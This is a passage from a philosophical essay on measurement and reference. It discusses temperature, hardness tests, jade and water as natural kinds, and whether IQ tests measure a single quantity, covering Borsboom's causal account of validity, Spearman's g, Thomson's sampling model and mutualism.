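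In *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), Eran Tal reaches a related position by studying modern standards. He asks when disagreement between instruments indicates error and when it means that they measure different quantities. Scientists cannot tell from the readings alone, because they can always explain a difference by supposing an undetected error. On Tal's view, they decide by modelling each instrument, correcting its readings for the disturbances in the model, and checking whether the corrected results agree within their stated uncertainties. Regnault could have defended mercury thermometers in this way, by modelling how each kind of glass expands.

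Tal's main example is the world's official time. Laboratories calculate it from many atomic clocks and give more weight to those that have stayed closest to past calculations. According to Isaac, Tal concludes that the laboratories' achievement is primarily knowledge of a regularity "in the behaviour of instruments", and that the clocks' stability cannot be divided into a part due to people and a part due to nature.

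Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, finds this too modest. He considers a new method that scientists calibrate against an old one where both work and then use far beyond that range. The two methods might agree in the shared range but measure different things, a difficulty Pouillet faced when he used his thermocouple down to the freezing point of mercury. Jalloh objects that an account like Tal's lets us say only that scientists assume the methods measure a common quantity. He offers dimensional analysis, the study of how quantities combine in physical equations, to justify that assumption.

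Isaac accepts the history that Chang and Tal tell but denies that it rules out realism. He relies on two features of successful measurement, convergence and precision. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin found the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan found it from the charge on oil drops. Their values agreed, even though Millikan's theory treated the jittering as noise. The measurements also became more precise. Physicists knew the number to two or three digits at first, to four by 1911 and to more than nine by 2014. They could not have achieved this by adjusting their concepts, because the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone uses them to measure. If nature had not been stable at that value, repeated measurements would have kept disagreeing.

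Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal fixed points, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and that the pattern of distances between them will survive any change of theory. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the pattern of distances depends on the scale. On Thomson's 1854 scale, the gap between the freezing points of oxygen and water is about 2.2 times the gap between the freezing and boiling points of water. On his 1848 scale, it is about 5.2 times. The order of the points does survive a change of scale, and so does the agreement between different methods on where the points are.

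With that correction, the realist has the stronger argument about temperature. Chang is right that people improved thermometers without inspecting the quantity behind the readings, but that concerns how they came to know the quantity, and a word's referent can be settled before anyone is able to check it. Coherence also needs an explanation when it extends to things that nobody adjusted to fit. Agreement among thermometers proves little, because makers worked hard to produce it. But nobody arranged for ideal steam engines and air engines to have the same efficiency, or for the light in an oven to have the same temperature as its walls. If these had each ranked hot bodies differently, as various hardness tests rank hard ones, "temperature" would not have had a single referent, however carefully each method was applied.

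## When a test picks out no single kind

For thousands of years Chinese craftsmen carved jade, mostly nephrite, a tough stone that contains calcium, magnesium and iron. In the eighteenth century traders began bringing large amounts of a similar stone from Burma. The French mineralogist Alexis Damour analysed it in 1863 and found a different mineral, rich in sodium and aluminium, which he named jadeite. Both stones take a high polish, and people call both jade. Anyone who tests for jade by look and feel will therefore accept two different kinds of stone.

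Putnam allowed for such cases with a series of "fallback" conditions, which apply if a teacher's glass of "water" turns out not to hold the usual liquid. He never set out the whole series, but his examples suggest how it works. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, and travellers would have reported that Twin Earth had only the XYZ kind. If the samples had so many structures that none of them mattered, surface features would have determined what counted as water. Diseases fall at various points between these cases. Patients with tuberculosis share a cause, while the typical cases of some other diseases turned out to share only their symptoms.

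Putnam overstated how alike the two jades are. He wrote that the Chinese do not recognise a difference, but Chinese dealers have a separate word for jadeite, *feicui*. Hoefer and Martí (2018), in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*, add that simple tests of colour and hardness distinguish the minerals. Weighing them in water also works, because jadeite is about a tenth denser than nephrite.

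A buyer can still be wrong about jade, because dealers sometimes use the name to sell serpentine, a softer green stone that is neither nephrite nor jadeite. A word for a kind can cover two natures because a stone can count as jade if it has either. This does not work for a quantity such as hardness, because if "harder" meant "harder by one test or another", two stones could each be harder than the other.

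### Scratches, dents and bounces

In 1812 the German mineralogist Friedrich Mohs arranged ten minerals so that each one scratches those below it. Talc is 1, gypsum 2, calcite 3, fluorite 4, apatite 5, orthoclase 6, quartz 7, topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. The numbers give only an order. The step from corundum to diamond is far larger than the step from calcite to fluorite by almost any other measure of hardness.

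Engineers needed a test for metal parts. In 1900 the Swedish engineer Johan August Brinell described a method in which a machine presses a steel ball into the metal, and the operator divides the load by the area of the dent. In the 1920s two engineers at the British firm Vickers replaced the ball with a diamond pyramid. If *F* is the load in kilograms-force and *d* is the average diagonal of the square dent in millimetres, the Vickers number is

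HV = 1.854 *F* / *d*².

A load of 10 kilograms that leaves a dent with diagonals of 0.3 millimetres gives a hardness number of 18.54/0.09, or 206. The pyramid makes a dent of the same shape at every depth, so the number hardly changes with the load unless the load is very small. A ball's dent changes shape as the ball sinks, so a Brinell number depends partly on the load.

Albert Shore's scleroscope, an American instrument of 1907, drops a small diamond-tipped hammer onto the metal and registers how high it bounces. Soft steel absorbs much of the hammer's energy as it dents, so the bounce is low. On steel, all three instruments give the same ranking. The standard conversion tables include these values, with approximate figures for the scleroscope:

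| Vickers | Brinell | Scleroscope |
|---|---|---|
| 238 | 226 | 34 |
| 392 | 371 | 54 |
| 513 | 481 | 67 |

The tests rank some other materials differently. Quartz has a Mohs number of 7 and pyrite, or fool's gold, has one between 6 and 6.5, so quartz is harder by scratching. But pyrite has a Vickers number of about 1,500 and quartz about 1,200, so pyrite is harder by indentation. The scleroscope's hammer can bounce higher off springy rubber than off mild steel, which makes the rubber harder by rebound, although a thumb can dent the rubber and not the steel.

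Each hardness test sets off a different mixture of processes. A point dragged across a brittle mineral chips and cracks it, while a pyramid pressed in slowly makes more of the mineral flow out of the way. Rubber stores the energy of a falling hammer and returns it. The Vickers formula doesn't work for rubber because the dent closes up when the pyramid lifts, so its diagonal *d* is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous number. Rubber manufacturers therefore measure how far a point sinks in while a spring is still pressing on it.

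Even one crystal can have two scratch hardnesses. Kyanite, a blue mineral, has a Mohs number of about 5 along the length of the crystal and nearly 7 across it, so a steel knife, at about 5.5, scratches it lengthwise but not crosswise.

Regnault had good reason to blame his mercury thermometers when they disagreed, because their glass caused the disagreement, not the bath. An engineer can remove similar faults from a hardness test by polishing the surface or replacing a worn point. But even after these corrections, the two tests still disagree, because quartz scratches pyrite and yet the pyramid sinks further into quartz than into pyrite. Cracking is a disturbance to someone who wants to know how a mineral flows, but it matters a lot to someone who wants a watch glass that stays clear. The ordinary use of "hard" doesn't show which of them has the right quantity in mind.

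### Mark Wilson's façades

In *Wandering Significance* (2006), the philosopher Mark Wilson used hardness as one of his main examples against the assumption that a person who understands a word such as "hard" has grasped a single property that settles once and for all what the word applies to. He compared the use of such words to an atlas of local maps that do not quite fit together. People judge hardness by squeezing a cushion, rapping on a table or scratching a stone. Each method suits certain materials and purposes, and people move from one to another without noticing any change in what they are judging. Wilson called such a collection of local practices a façade because it looks from the front like one solid building.

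One of his stories is about islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in flight, they call it a bird. If they first find one in the jungle with its crew sheltering inside, they call it a house and would deny that it is a bird. In either case they would think they were using the word as they always had. This is a problem for Putnam's account, because the intention to apply a word to things like the usual samples leads to opposite answers depending on where the islanders first saw the aeroplane.

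Field's treatment of Newton's "mass" deals with part of the difficulty. If "harder" partially refers to several quantities, "diamond is harder than talc" is true because it holds for all of them, and "quartz is harder than pyrite" is neither true nor false. But Newton's two masses are both defined for every body, whereas each hardness test works only on some materials. Soft rubber, for example, has no useful place on the Mohs scale. To apply Field's method to steel and rubber, someone must first decide which tests count, and, as Wilson points out, people make such decisions piecemeal.

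Hardness numbers are still useful, chiefly because engineers compare materials of one family. In *The Hardness of Metals* (1951), the physicist David Tabor explained why indentation works so well for metals. The pressure needed to push a point into a metal is about three times the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, so the hardness number is a good guide to strength. For ordinary steels, the stress needed to pull a bar apart, in megapascals, is about 3.45 times the Brinell number. An inspector can therefore estimate that a part with a Brinell number of 200 should withstand about 690 megapascals, without having to break it.

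The factor of 3.45 does not apply to other metals, and the standards bodies publish separate conversion tables for steel, brass and aluminium. Predicting wear from the Brinell number alone is also risky. The manganese steel used in rock crushers has a Brinell number of only about 200 when new, but repeated blows can raise the number at its surface to about 500. It can outlast steels that were harder at the start.

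Engineers follow Bridgman's advice when they write "206 HV 10", which names both the test and the load, and when they do not treat the result as interchangeable with a Mohs number. Yet they reject a Vickers reading from a sheet so thin that the support underneath affected it, because they want to measure the sheet alone. Within its own range, each test responds to something that a faulty reading can misrepresent. In metals, this is mostly resistance to permanent deformation. But the general word "hardness", which covers steel, rubber and quartz, does not name a single quantity.

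### Kinds without an essence

The members of some groups have much more in common than hard things do, although they share no single defining feature. Tigers are striped, large, solitary and good at killing deer, but a tiger may lack any one of these traits. Richard Boyd thought species were typical natural kinds for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists his account among those that reduce kinds to clusters of properties. In such a cluster, the properties regularly occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For tigers, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and the demands of a similar way of life. Boyd called the clusters homeostatic, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

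This differs from defining "tiger" by a list of properties and counting anything that has enough of them. A striped robot might have most of the listed properties, but they would not come from a tiger's ancestry or growth. Boyd also held that for a word to refer to a cluster, the kind must causally regulate people's use of the word, so that what they say with it tends over time to become approximately true of the kind. Hunters who believe that tigers avoid water will eventually see tigers swim and drop the belief. This can happen without anyone knowing what holds the cluster together.

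A test for a cluster kind can therefore be wrong, much as the touchstone was wrong about gold. Someone who identifies tigers by their orange coats will miss white tigers, which lack the orange pigment because of a mutation in one gene. In other cases there is no right answer, as with the offspring of a lion and a tigress. It gets half its genes from each species, and more research into its ancestry would not show that it is really a tiger. Boyd expects such borderline cases, because the mechanisms that hold a cluster together work imperfectly and one species evolves gradually into another.

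Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, objects that making mechanisms central restricts the theory too much. He asks instead whether properties cluster stably enough to support inferences, whatever the reason. This is sensible for classification, since biologists relied on species long before they knew about genes. The mechanism matters more when people want to extend a test. Properties that have clustered in every case so far may stop doing so in a new setting, and knowing what holds them together is often the only way to foresee this. Among steels, for example, resistance to dents and resistance to scratches go together because both depend on how easily the metal flows, so an engineer has reason to expect the link to fail for glass, which cracks.

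### Is water one kind?

Philosophers of chemistry have challenged even "water", the standard example of a word for something with a single hidden nature. Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, observes that a single H₂O molecule is not water, since it has no temperature and cannot quench thirst. In the liquid, molecules constantly link into clusters and separate again, and some split into charged fragments (ions), in proportions that change with temperature and pressure. Needham argues that this great range of structures counts as one substance, and not as a family of related ones, because large-scale behaviour settles which samples are the same substance. On his account, chemists then investigate the microscopic structures of what they have already grouped together.

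His main tool is a rule that the physicist Willard Gibbs derived in the nineteenth century. If a system at equilibrium contains *c* independent substances in *f* phases, such as solid, liquid and vapour, then the number of conditions that can vary independently is

*c* − *f* + 2.

For pure water boiling in a kettle, *c* is 1 and *f* is 2, so only one condition can vary. Fixing the pressure therefore fixes the temperature until the kettle is empty. If the kettle holds water and alcohol, *c* is 2, and the temperature climbs as the alcohol boils away. A cook with a thermometer could tell that the kettle held more than one substance without knowing anything about molecules.

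Gibbs also showed that mixing two different substances raises their total entropy by a definite amount, however similar they are, while mixing two portions of one substance does not. This test distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium in place of the ordinary form. But it also distinguishes orthowater from parawater, two varieties of the ordinary molecule that differ only in whether the spins of their hydrogen nuclei are aligned. Gibbs's phase rule groups these two together. Needham's large-scale criteria therefore have their own problem, since they can give conflicting results about what counts as one substance.

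Putnam's account requires the terms of ordinary speech and chemistry to correspond, so that chemists can discover which of their kinds "water" had named. Michael Weisberg argues that they do not, because chemists use several more specific terms and choose among them according to context. An ice cube of heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, sinks in a glass of ordinary water, and a person who drank only heavy water would eventually die. Yet every lake contains a little deuterium, about one atom for every 6,400 of ordinary hydrogen. Chemists can measure the proportion exactly, but their measurements do not show how much deuterium a liquid may contain and still be what English speakers call water.

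Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss used such facts to argue more broadly that Kripke and Putnam's theory needs microscopic essences, which chemistry does not supply. They concluded that philosophers should go back to explaining words like "water" by clusters of descriptions, some of which count more than others.

Hoefer and Martí reply that the complications are real but follow a pattern. Under given conditions, water always settles into the same mixture of structures. If someone set aside a bucket of pure parawater, it would return to the usual mixture within hours. If someone could fill a bucket with separate H₂O molecules, they would also form clusters and ions and become ordinary water. On this view, the common feature of all water is that it consists predominantly of H₂O molecules in whatever arrangements they naturally settle into.

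Hoefer and Martí also argue that descriptions would pick out the wrong things. The Europeans who first named platinum could not have described it in a way that excluded palladium, a similar metal. But they had samples of platinum, and Hoefer and Martí think they succeeded in naming that metal alone. Hoefer and Martí consider the idea of a liquid that matches water in every observable respect but has a different structure incoherent, because chemists could discover the different structure only by an experiment in which the two liquids behaved differently.

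Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, answers that this stretches the word "structure" until it means very little. Most of the atoms in liquid water do not belong to separate H₂O molecules, if molecules linked in clusters are not counted. The links also account for water's unusually high boiling point. Researchers have not settled on a model of how the liquid is arranged. Häggqvist remarks that one can say water's microstructure exists and can be specified, but one can say the same of "the microstructure of Borneo". He adds that rejecting essences does not mean doubting atoms or molecules. Both sides accept the same chemistry but disagree about how to classify what it describes.

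Häggqvist is right that the formula H₂O does not describe the structure of the liquid. But a test can fix a word's reference without such a structure. It needs the samples to share something that normally makes them pass, and being formed from H₂O molecules seems to be enough. Hydrogen sulphide, H₂S, has sulphur in place of oxygen. Its molecules attract one another much more weakly, so it boils at about −60°C. The links between molecules explain water's boiling point, but water has those links because of the molecules it is formed from. The challenge still applies to borderline cases, because "predominantly" is vague and no discovery about H₂O will determine exactly how much deuterium is too much. In that respect "water" resembles "tiger" more than Putnam's examples suggest, although its central cases are much clearer.

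Seifert's *Why water may not be a natural kind after all* raises a further doubt. Something must be stable to count as a substance, and chemists judge stability under conditions that they choose. In 1982, for instance, they lowered the standard pressure from 101,325 pascals to 100,000. Seifert concludes that stability depends on people's minds and that substances are therefore not natural kinds in the realist's sense. But people's choice of a standard pressure doesn't change how a substance behaves at any given pressure. Water boils at 100°C at 101,325 pascals and at about 99.6°C at 100,000, whichever pressure is the standard.

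### Telling the outcomes apart

There are at least five possibilities for what, if anything, a measured term refers to. Its users cannot directly observe which one holds, but the possibilities differ in how the results of independent tests compare, what happens to the exceptions, and whether predictions still hold when conditions change. Tests are independent here if they work by different processes and nobody has adjusted one to match another.

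| What lies behind the term | Independent tests | Exceptions | Predictions in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind or quantity | Agree, and agree better as people correct for disturbances | Have causes in the test or its surroundings | Mostly hold |
| A property cluster | Agree on typical cases and differ at the edges | Some have causes; others are borderline, with no right answer | Hold while the mechanism keeps working |
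| Several kinds or quantities | Agree within certain groups of cases and differ regularly between them | Fall into groups, each with its own explanation | Hold within a group and fail across groups |
| An index | Agree as far as their ingredients and weights are alike | Are cases with an unusual mix of scores | Hold while the ingredients keep their usual relations |
| Nothing | Agree, if at all, because the testers share a habit or belief | Pile up, each with its own excuse | Fail, or succeed for unrelated reasons |

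Temperature belongs in the top row, tigers under property clusters, and hardness under several quantities. Phlogiston belongs in the bottom row, and its defenders' remarks about weight are typical of the excuses made in such cases.

An index combines several indicators into one number, which need not correspond to any cause of them. Suppose a manufacturer scores floor coatings out of 100 for resistance to scratches and to dents. Coating A scores 80 and 50, and coating B scores 60 and 75. If the two scores count equally, B ranks higher, with 67.5 to A's 65. If scratches count for three quarters of the total, A ranks higher, with 72.5 to B's 63.75. Neither weighting is more accurate, because the index does not measure a single property of toughness that both coatings have in some amount. A school with many chairs and few high heels may still have good reason to give scratches more weight, because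 its floors are more likely to be scratched than dented.

None of these signs is conclusive. Testers may agree consistently because they were trained the same way, as with the village priests who examine people for possession. A gap between tests may close once someone finds the disturbance, as happened repeatedly with thermometers, so a first conflict is weak evidence that the tests measure two quantities. The evidence is stronger when the gap survives every correction and each test still predicts something the other does not. For example, scratch tests of hardness predict which watch glass will stay clear, and indentation tests predict which steel bar will bend.

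The range of cases matters as much as the number of tests. An engineer who worked only with steel would find that three instruments using different processes ranked samples alike, with most exceptions coming from rough surfaces or thin sheets, and that the readings predicted strength in steels he had never tried. He would have good reason to think that hardness was a single quantity, and he might never discover that it is not by testing more steel.

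## Intelligence as a disputed case, 1955 to the present

Psychologists who study intelligence have roughly the kind of evidence that the engineer had about steel. An IQ test is made up of smaller tests, such as explaining words, continuing a series of numbers or copying a pattern with coloured blocks. These look quite different, but people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Adults who take the IQ test again years later usually rank in much the same order, and the scores predict school grades fairly well. "Intelligence" might therefore name a single quantity, as "temperature" does. But the total score might also be an index, or the smaller tests might respond to several quantities that happen to go together in the people tested.

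### A place in a network

Boring defined intelligence by test scores, which gave critics no way to say that a test was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl offered a different kind of definition in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). They called an attribute such as intelligence or anxiety a construct, and held that it gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws connecting it with other constructs and with observable things.

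Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist and critic of this view, illustrates it in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003). Suppose that in the network, intelligence rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour. A psychologist finds that IQ scores correlate at 0.5 with scores on a general knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, on a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). These correlations match the relations in the network, and on Borsboom's reading of Cronbach and Meehl, this match is what makes the IQ test valid. If the scores had matched nothing in the network, the psychologist could have concluded that the test was bad.

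Cronbach and Meehl compared intelligence tests with thermometers, which people had first checked against touch and later trusted over it. In the same way, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test for children because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a girl had an IQ of 135 and three of her teachers called her stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers.

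People had further reasons to prefer the thermometer, however. Cronbach and Meehl mentioned some, such as steady melting points and the kinetic theory, but described nothing comparable for Binet's test. When a test and a teacher disagree, one of them may well be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. To judge whether mental attributes are quantities, Sherry also prefers the history of temperature to the formal theories of measurement that psychologists usually consult. If he is right, the question is whether intelligence tests have anything like the melting points and gas laws that supported thermometers.

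### Whether everyone means the same thing

Operational definitions persisted in intelligence testing after 1955. Thorndike (1990), in *A Century of Ability Testing*, still wrote that tests "merely provide operational definitions of intelligence" and reveal nothing more basic about it. The philosopher Ned Block had criticised this position in *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis* (1976). He held that two doubtful doctrines, operationism and fictionalism (the view that a theoretical quantity is a useful fiction), had helped to produce IQ tests and were now being used to defend them.

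A defender of IQ tests can say that they measure intelligence because "intelligence" means what IQ tests measure. Block answered that this does not avoid the question, since we can still ask whether people who accept the definition use the word for the same quantity as people who reject it or have never considered it. He imagined someone defining a person's intelligence as the number of pounds a scale shows. Anyone can adopt that definition, but their word "intelligence" will then refer to weight, and they will have told us nothing about what the rest of us call intelligence. Block had worked out much of this earlier in "IQ, Heritability and Inequality" (1974), a two-part article with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin.

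Among children aged six to fourteen, the heavier ones will on average answer more questions correctly, know more words and be better at arithmetic, because they are older. A psychologist who tested only a group of schoolchildren of mixed ages could therefore find that readings from a weighing scale agreed moderately well with several other signs of mental ability, although weight plays no part in producing any of them.

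Linn (1989), in *Intelligence*, observes that intelligence is both a scientific and a folk concept, and that this often causes confusion. In popular use, the word suggests a capacity that people inherit and cannot change. A psychologist may use it without believing either. On the causal account, the two can still refer to the same quantity, just as Laplace and his opponents could both refer to temperature while disagreeing about what heat was. They do so if the differences that ordinary speakers notice and the differences in test scores have the same cause. Block's question is therefore partly about causes, so no definition can answer it.

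### Reference before laws

Borsboom's main objection to Cronbach and Meehl is that psychology lacks the networks their definition needs. A theory in physics may contain enough exact equations that only one quantity satisfies them all. Psychologists usually have a few loose correlations, which Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork". Many things besides intelligence rise with general knowledge and fall with criminal behaviour, including years of schooling and probably the number of books in a person's childhood home. Adding more such correlations may not help much to single out intelligence, since schooling shares most of them.

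Borsboom adds that defining a word by a network of laws assumes a descriptive theory of meaning, and fails for the reasons Kripke gave. Suppose psychologists discovered that intelligent people commit as many crimes as anyone else but get caught less often. They would say that they had been wrong about intelligence. If the whole network defined the word, they would have to say instead that nothing had ever been intelligence in that sense. Borsboom also points out that a psychologist should be able to suspect that a test measures intelligence before she has any laws to put in a network. Early users of thermometers suspected that they measured temperature before they had such laws.

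He therefore starts with reference. On his account, a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A test cannot measure attitudes to nuclear energy if there are no attitudes. The definition doesn't include a method for finding out whether a test is valid, and Borsboom thinks it shouldn't. Validity is a property a test has or lacks, while validation is the work of checking for it. He believes that most writing on the subject discusses validation and mistakes it for validity.

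The causal requirement also rules out several odd consequences of treating validity as correlation. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance, and their measured values might correlate perfectly, but someone who records the sound is not measuring the light. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8, yet nobody measures height with bathroom scales. If a carpenter measures rods that are all exactly the same length, the readings cannot correlate with length, even though the ruler works perfectly.

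Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give a further argument from the mathematics of testing. A latent variable is one that researchers infer from scores rather than observe. Suppose a psychologist concludes from two people's scores that John is more intelligent than Jane. The standard statistical theory lets her calculate how likely she is to have ranked them wrongly. This calculation makes sense only if the correct order can differ from the order of the scores, which an operational definition rules out, as it did for the physicist's bath.

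### Objections to Borsboom

This argument shows what psychologists commit themselves to when they talk about measuring intelligence, but not that the commitment is true. Borsboom accepts this, and calls the claim that a test is valid one of the more serious claims a scientist can make, and hard to prove or refute. A psychologist who only wants to predict which applicants will finish a course can avoid the commitment by calling the score a useful predictor.

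A harder problem is that Borsboom's definition makes a test valid for too many attributes. Poor eyesight lowers scores on a printed IQ test, so differences in eyesight cause some of the differences in scores. Under the definition, the test is therefore a valid test of eyesight. It is also valid for knowledge of English, patience and sleep the night before. Borsboom denies that validity comes in degrees, so he cannot say that the test is only slightly valid for eyesight. Elsewhere he describes a good test as one that lets through the effect of the intended attribute and blocks the effects of many others. That requirement is sensible, but it is not in his definition, and we can apply it only if we can say which attribute we intended.

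This difficulty is the qua problem, and the remedy is the same as for the cook's "heft". Psychologists need to describe the sort of cause they mean. They might say that intelligence is whatever ability people use in every kind of intellectual task and have in different amounts. This description is much shorter than Cronbach and Meehl's network, and most of what psychologists believe about intelligence could be false without affecting it. But there may be no ability that fits it. Borsboom is right that a whole network should not define the word, but he still needs part of one to specify which cause the word refers to.

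Other theorists object that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from scores, not of tests. Samuel Messick, the best-known of them, defined it as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions people base on scores. Borsboom replies with an invented test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these numbers measure nothing psychological" has excellent support, so it is valid on Messick's definition, even though the test is useless. Messick's supporters can answer that they meant only interpretations on which a test measures something. Borsboom responds that such an interpretation is good if the test does measure that thing, which was his own view. But Messick's concern with what people do with scores is still reasonable, because a test might measure an ability accurately and still be a bad way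 to choose nurses.

### Differences between people

Borsboom and his colleagues defend only the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's score. This restriction weakens the comparison with temperature.

Borsboom and colleagues describe Einstein working on the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes down 13. Perception, memory and insight are all part of this account, but intelligence plays no additional part. Two other people may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he loses track of a series of patterns and the other because he cannot imagine a shape rotating. Borsboom and colleagues contrast this with thermometers, in which the same process produces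 different readings.

They also contrast intelligence with height. If Einstein had worn thick-soled shoes, he could have reached a higher shelf, and so could a taller man in ordinary shoes. The change within one person and the difference between two people have the same effect. Nobody has shown this for intelligence, because psychologists usually test many people once and compare their scores. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which some people's scores varied over time along one dimension, others' along two, and so on. When they analysed the differences between these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two dimensions fitted very well, though it was the wrong model for most individuals.

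This restriction is more serious than it may seem. On the causal account of a quantity, if a body had had more of it, with everything else the same, the instrument would have given a higher reading. That is a claim about a single body. If we give it up, it becomes unclear what differs when two people differ in intelligence. One car may use more fuel than another because it is heavier, while a third uses more because its engine is worn. We can rank all three by fuel consumption, and the differences are real and have causes, but no single quantity inside the cars accounts for the ranking. The same could be true of differences in intelligence.

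### Measuring and indexing

Sociologists often combine income, education and neighbourhood into a figure for socioeconomic status. A pay rise increases a person's status in this sense, but an increase in status does not cause a pay rise. The figure depends on its indicators, whereas a temperature reading depends on the temperature. Borsboom therefore says that sociologists construct socioeconomic status rather than measure it, a procedure he calls indexing. One can ask whether a question about income captures people's real income, but whether income should count for a third or half of the total is a matter of convention and usefulness.

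Eric Turkheimer, who studies the genetics of behaviour, doubts that psychologists should treat IQ as a measurement, as they usually do. On the website of the Genetics and Human Agency project, he compares IQ to an imaginary "health quotient". Such a number would usefully describe people's current state, but nobody would look for a health centre in the brain or for health genes. He also doubts that the positive correlations between mental tests are enough to show that intelligence is more than a description of this kind.

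The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish that IQ is an index. Signs of health go together partly because of a few widespread causes, such as smoking and old age. If one such cause accounted for most of the correlations, a health quotient would be a rough measurement of it. So we need to know what produces the correlations between mental tests, and psychologists have mostly tried to find out by analyzing the scores statistically.

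### What one factor can show

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, which he later called *g*, accounts for the correlations. Arthur Jensen dedicated *The g Factor* (1998), a long defence of the idea, to Spearman as its "discoverer". In the one-factor model, a person's score on test *i* is

*xᵢ* = *λᵢg* + *eᵢ*.

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, *λᵢ* is the test's loading, which says how strongly the score depends on *g*, and *eᵢ* is everything that affects this test alone. If all scores have the same spread and the *e* terms are unrelated to one another and to *g*, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

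*rᵢⱼ* = *λᵢλⱼ*.

Suppose that four tests have loadings on *g* of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation should then be 0.56 between the first two tests and 0.30 between the last two, and the product of these correlations is 0.168. The product is the same for the first and third tests (0.48) and the second and fourth (0.35), and for the remaining pairs (0.40 and 0.42). The model fails if the data do not follow this pattern. Its simple form usually does fail for large sets of tests, because some of them, such as vocabulary and reading, have more in common than *g* predicts. Psychologists then add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and keep *g* for what all the tests share. This general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on language models.

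When the model does fit, the test scores are correlated as they would be if they had a common cause, meaning one variable whose differences produce the differences in scores. The correlations might have another explanation. Borsboom and colleagues describe a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard latent variable model perfectly, although no coin-tossing ability produced them. Even if something does underlie the scores, the fit doesn't establish its form, because a model with five continuous factors predicts the same averages and correlations as a model that sorts people into six types.

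### Thomson's thousand elements

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, had proposed a more troubling alternative by 1916, in which the mind contains many small independent elements and each test draws on some of them. He did not say what the elements were, and they could be habits, pieces of knowledge or connections in the brain.

Let there be 1,000 elements. Each person has a different amount of each, and having a lot of one makes it no more likely that the person has a lot of another. Each test draws on 500 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their amounts. The correlation between two tests follows in three steps:

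1. Half of the first test's 500 elements should also be in the second test, so the two are expected to share 250.
2. If each element adds 1 unit to the variance, the usual measure of spread, then each test has a variance of 500. The shared elements give the two tests a covariance, or joint variation, of 250.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is 250/500, or 0.5.

The overlap will vary a little by chance. About 95% of pairs of tests will share between 234 and 266 elements, which gives correlations between 0.47 and 0.53. The one-factor model will fit these scores well, with a loading of about 0.71 for every test (since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5), even though the model that produced the scores contains no general ability.

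The tests need not be equally broad. If a test draws on a fraction *p* of the elements, its expected loading is √*p*. A test that uses 810 of 1,000 elements will have a loading of 0.9, and one that uses 250 will have a loading of 0.5. The two tests should share about 202 elements and have a correlation of 0.45, which is the product of their loadings. Random overlap thus produces the pattern that Spearman took as evidence for *g*.

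The total of a person's 1,000 elements, which someone might propose to call "general intelligence", does not cause the test scores, although the average of many tests will track it closely. If a drug improved a single element, the total would rise, but scores would improve only on the half of the tests that used that element. By contrast, a change in the temperature of a bath affects every thermometer in it. The description "an ability that people use in every intellectual task" therefore fits nothing in Thomson's model, and a term that depended on it would refer to nothing, even though the tests would agree as well as before.

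The main weakness of Thomson's model is that it leaves the elements vague. According to Han van der Maas and colleagues, Jensen objected that the model does not fit the pattern of correlations between tests. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. Thomson could have answered that we cannot tell by looking which elements two tasks share. That may be true, but it makes the model hard to test.

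### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in "A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence" (2006). They took the term from biology, where it means a relationship between species that benefits both. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations in arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. Abilities that begin independently may therefore become correlated as children grow.

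In the model, each ability has a limit set by the person's genes and circumstances, and it also gets a boost from the others. When two abilities have finished growing, their levels *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy

*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the limits each ability would reach alone and *c* is the strength of the help. Let *c* be 0.2. Anna has a limit of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning, and she ends up at 12.5 in each. Ben has a limit of 15 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning. He reaches about 17.7 in vocabulary and 13.5 in reasoning, so he reasons better than Anna although their limits for reasoning were the same. Across a large population in which the two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the abilities will have a correlation of about 0.38. With more abilities and suitable values of *c*, the model yields a general factor.

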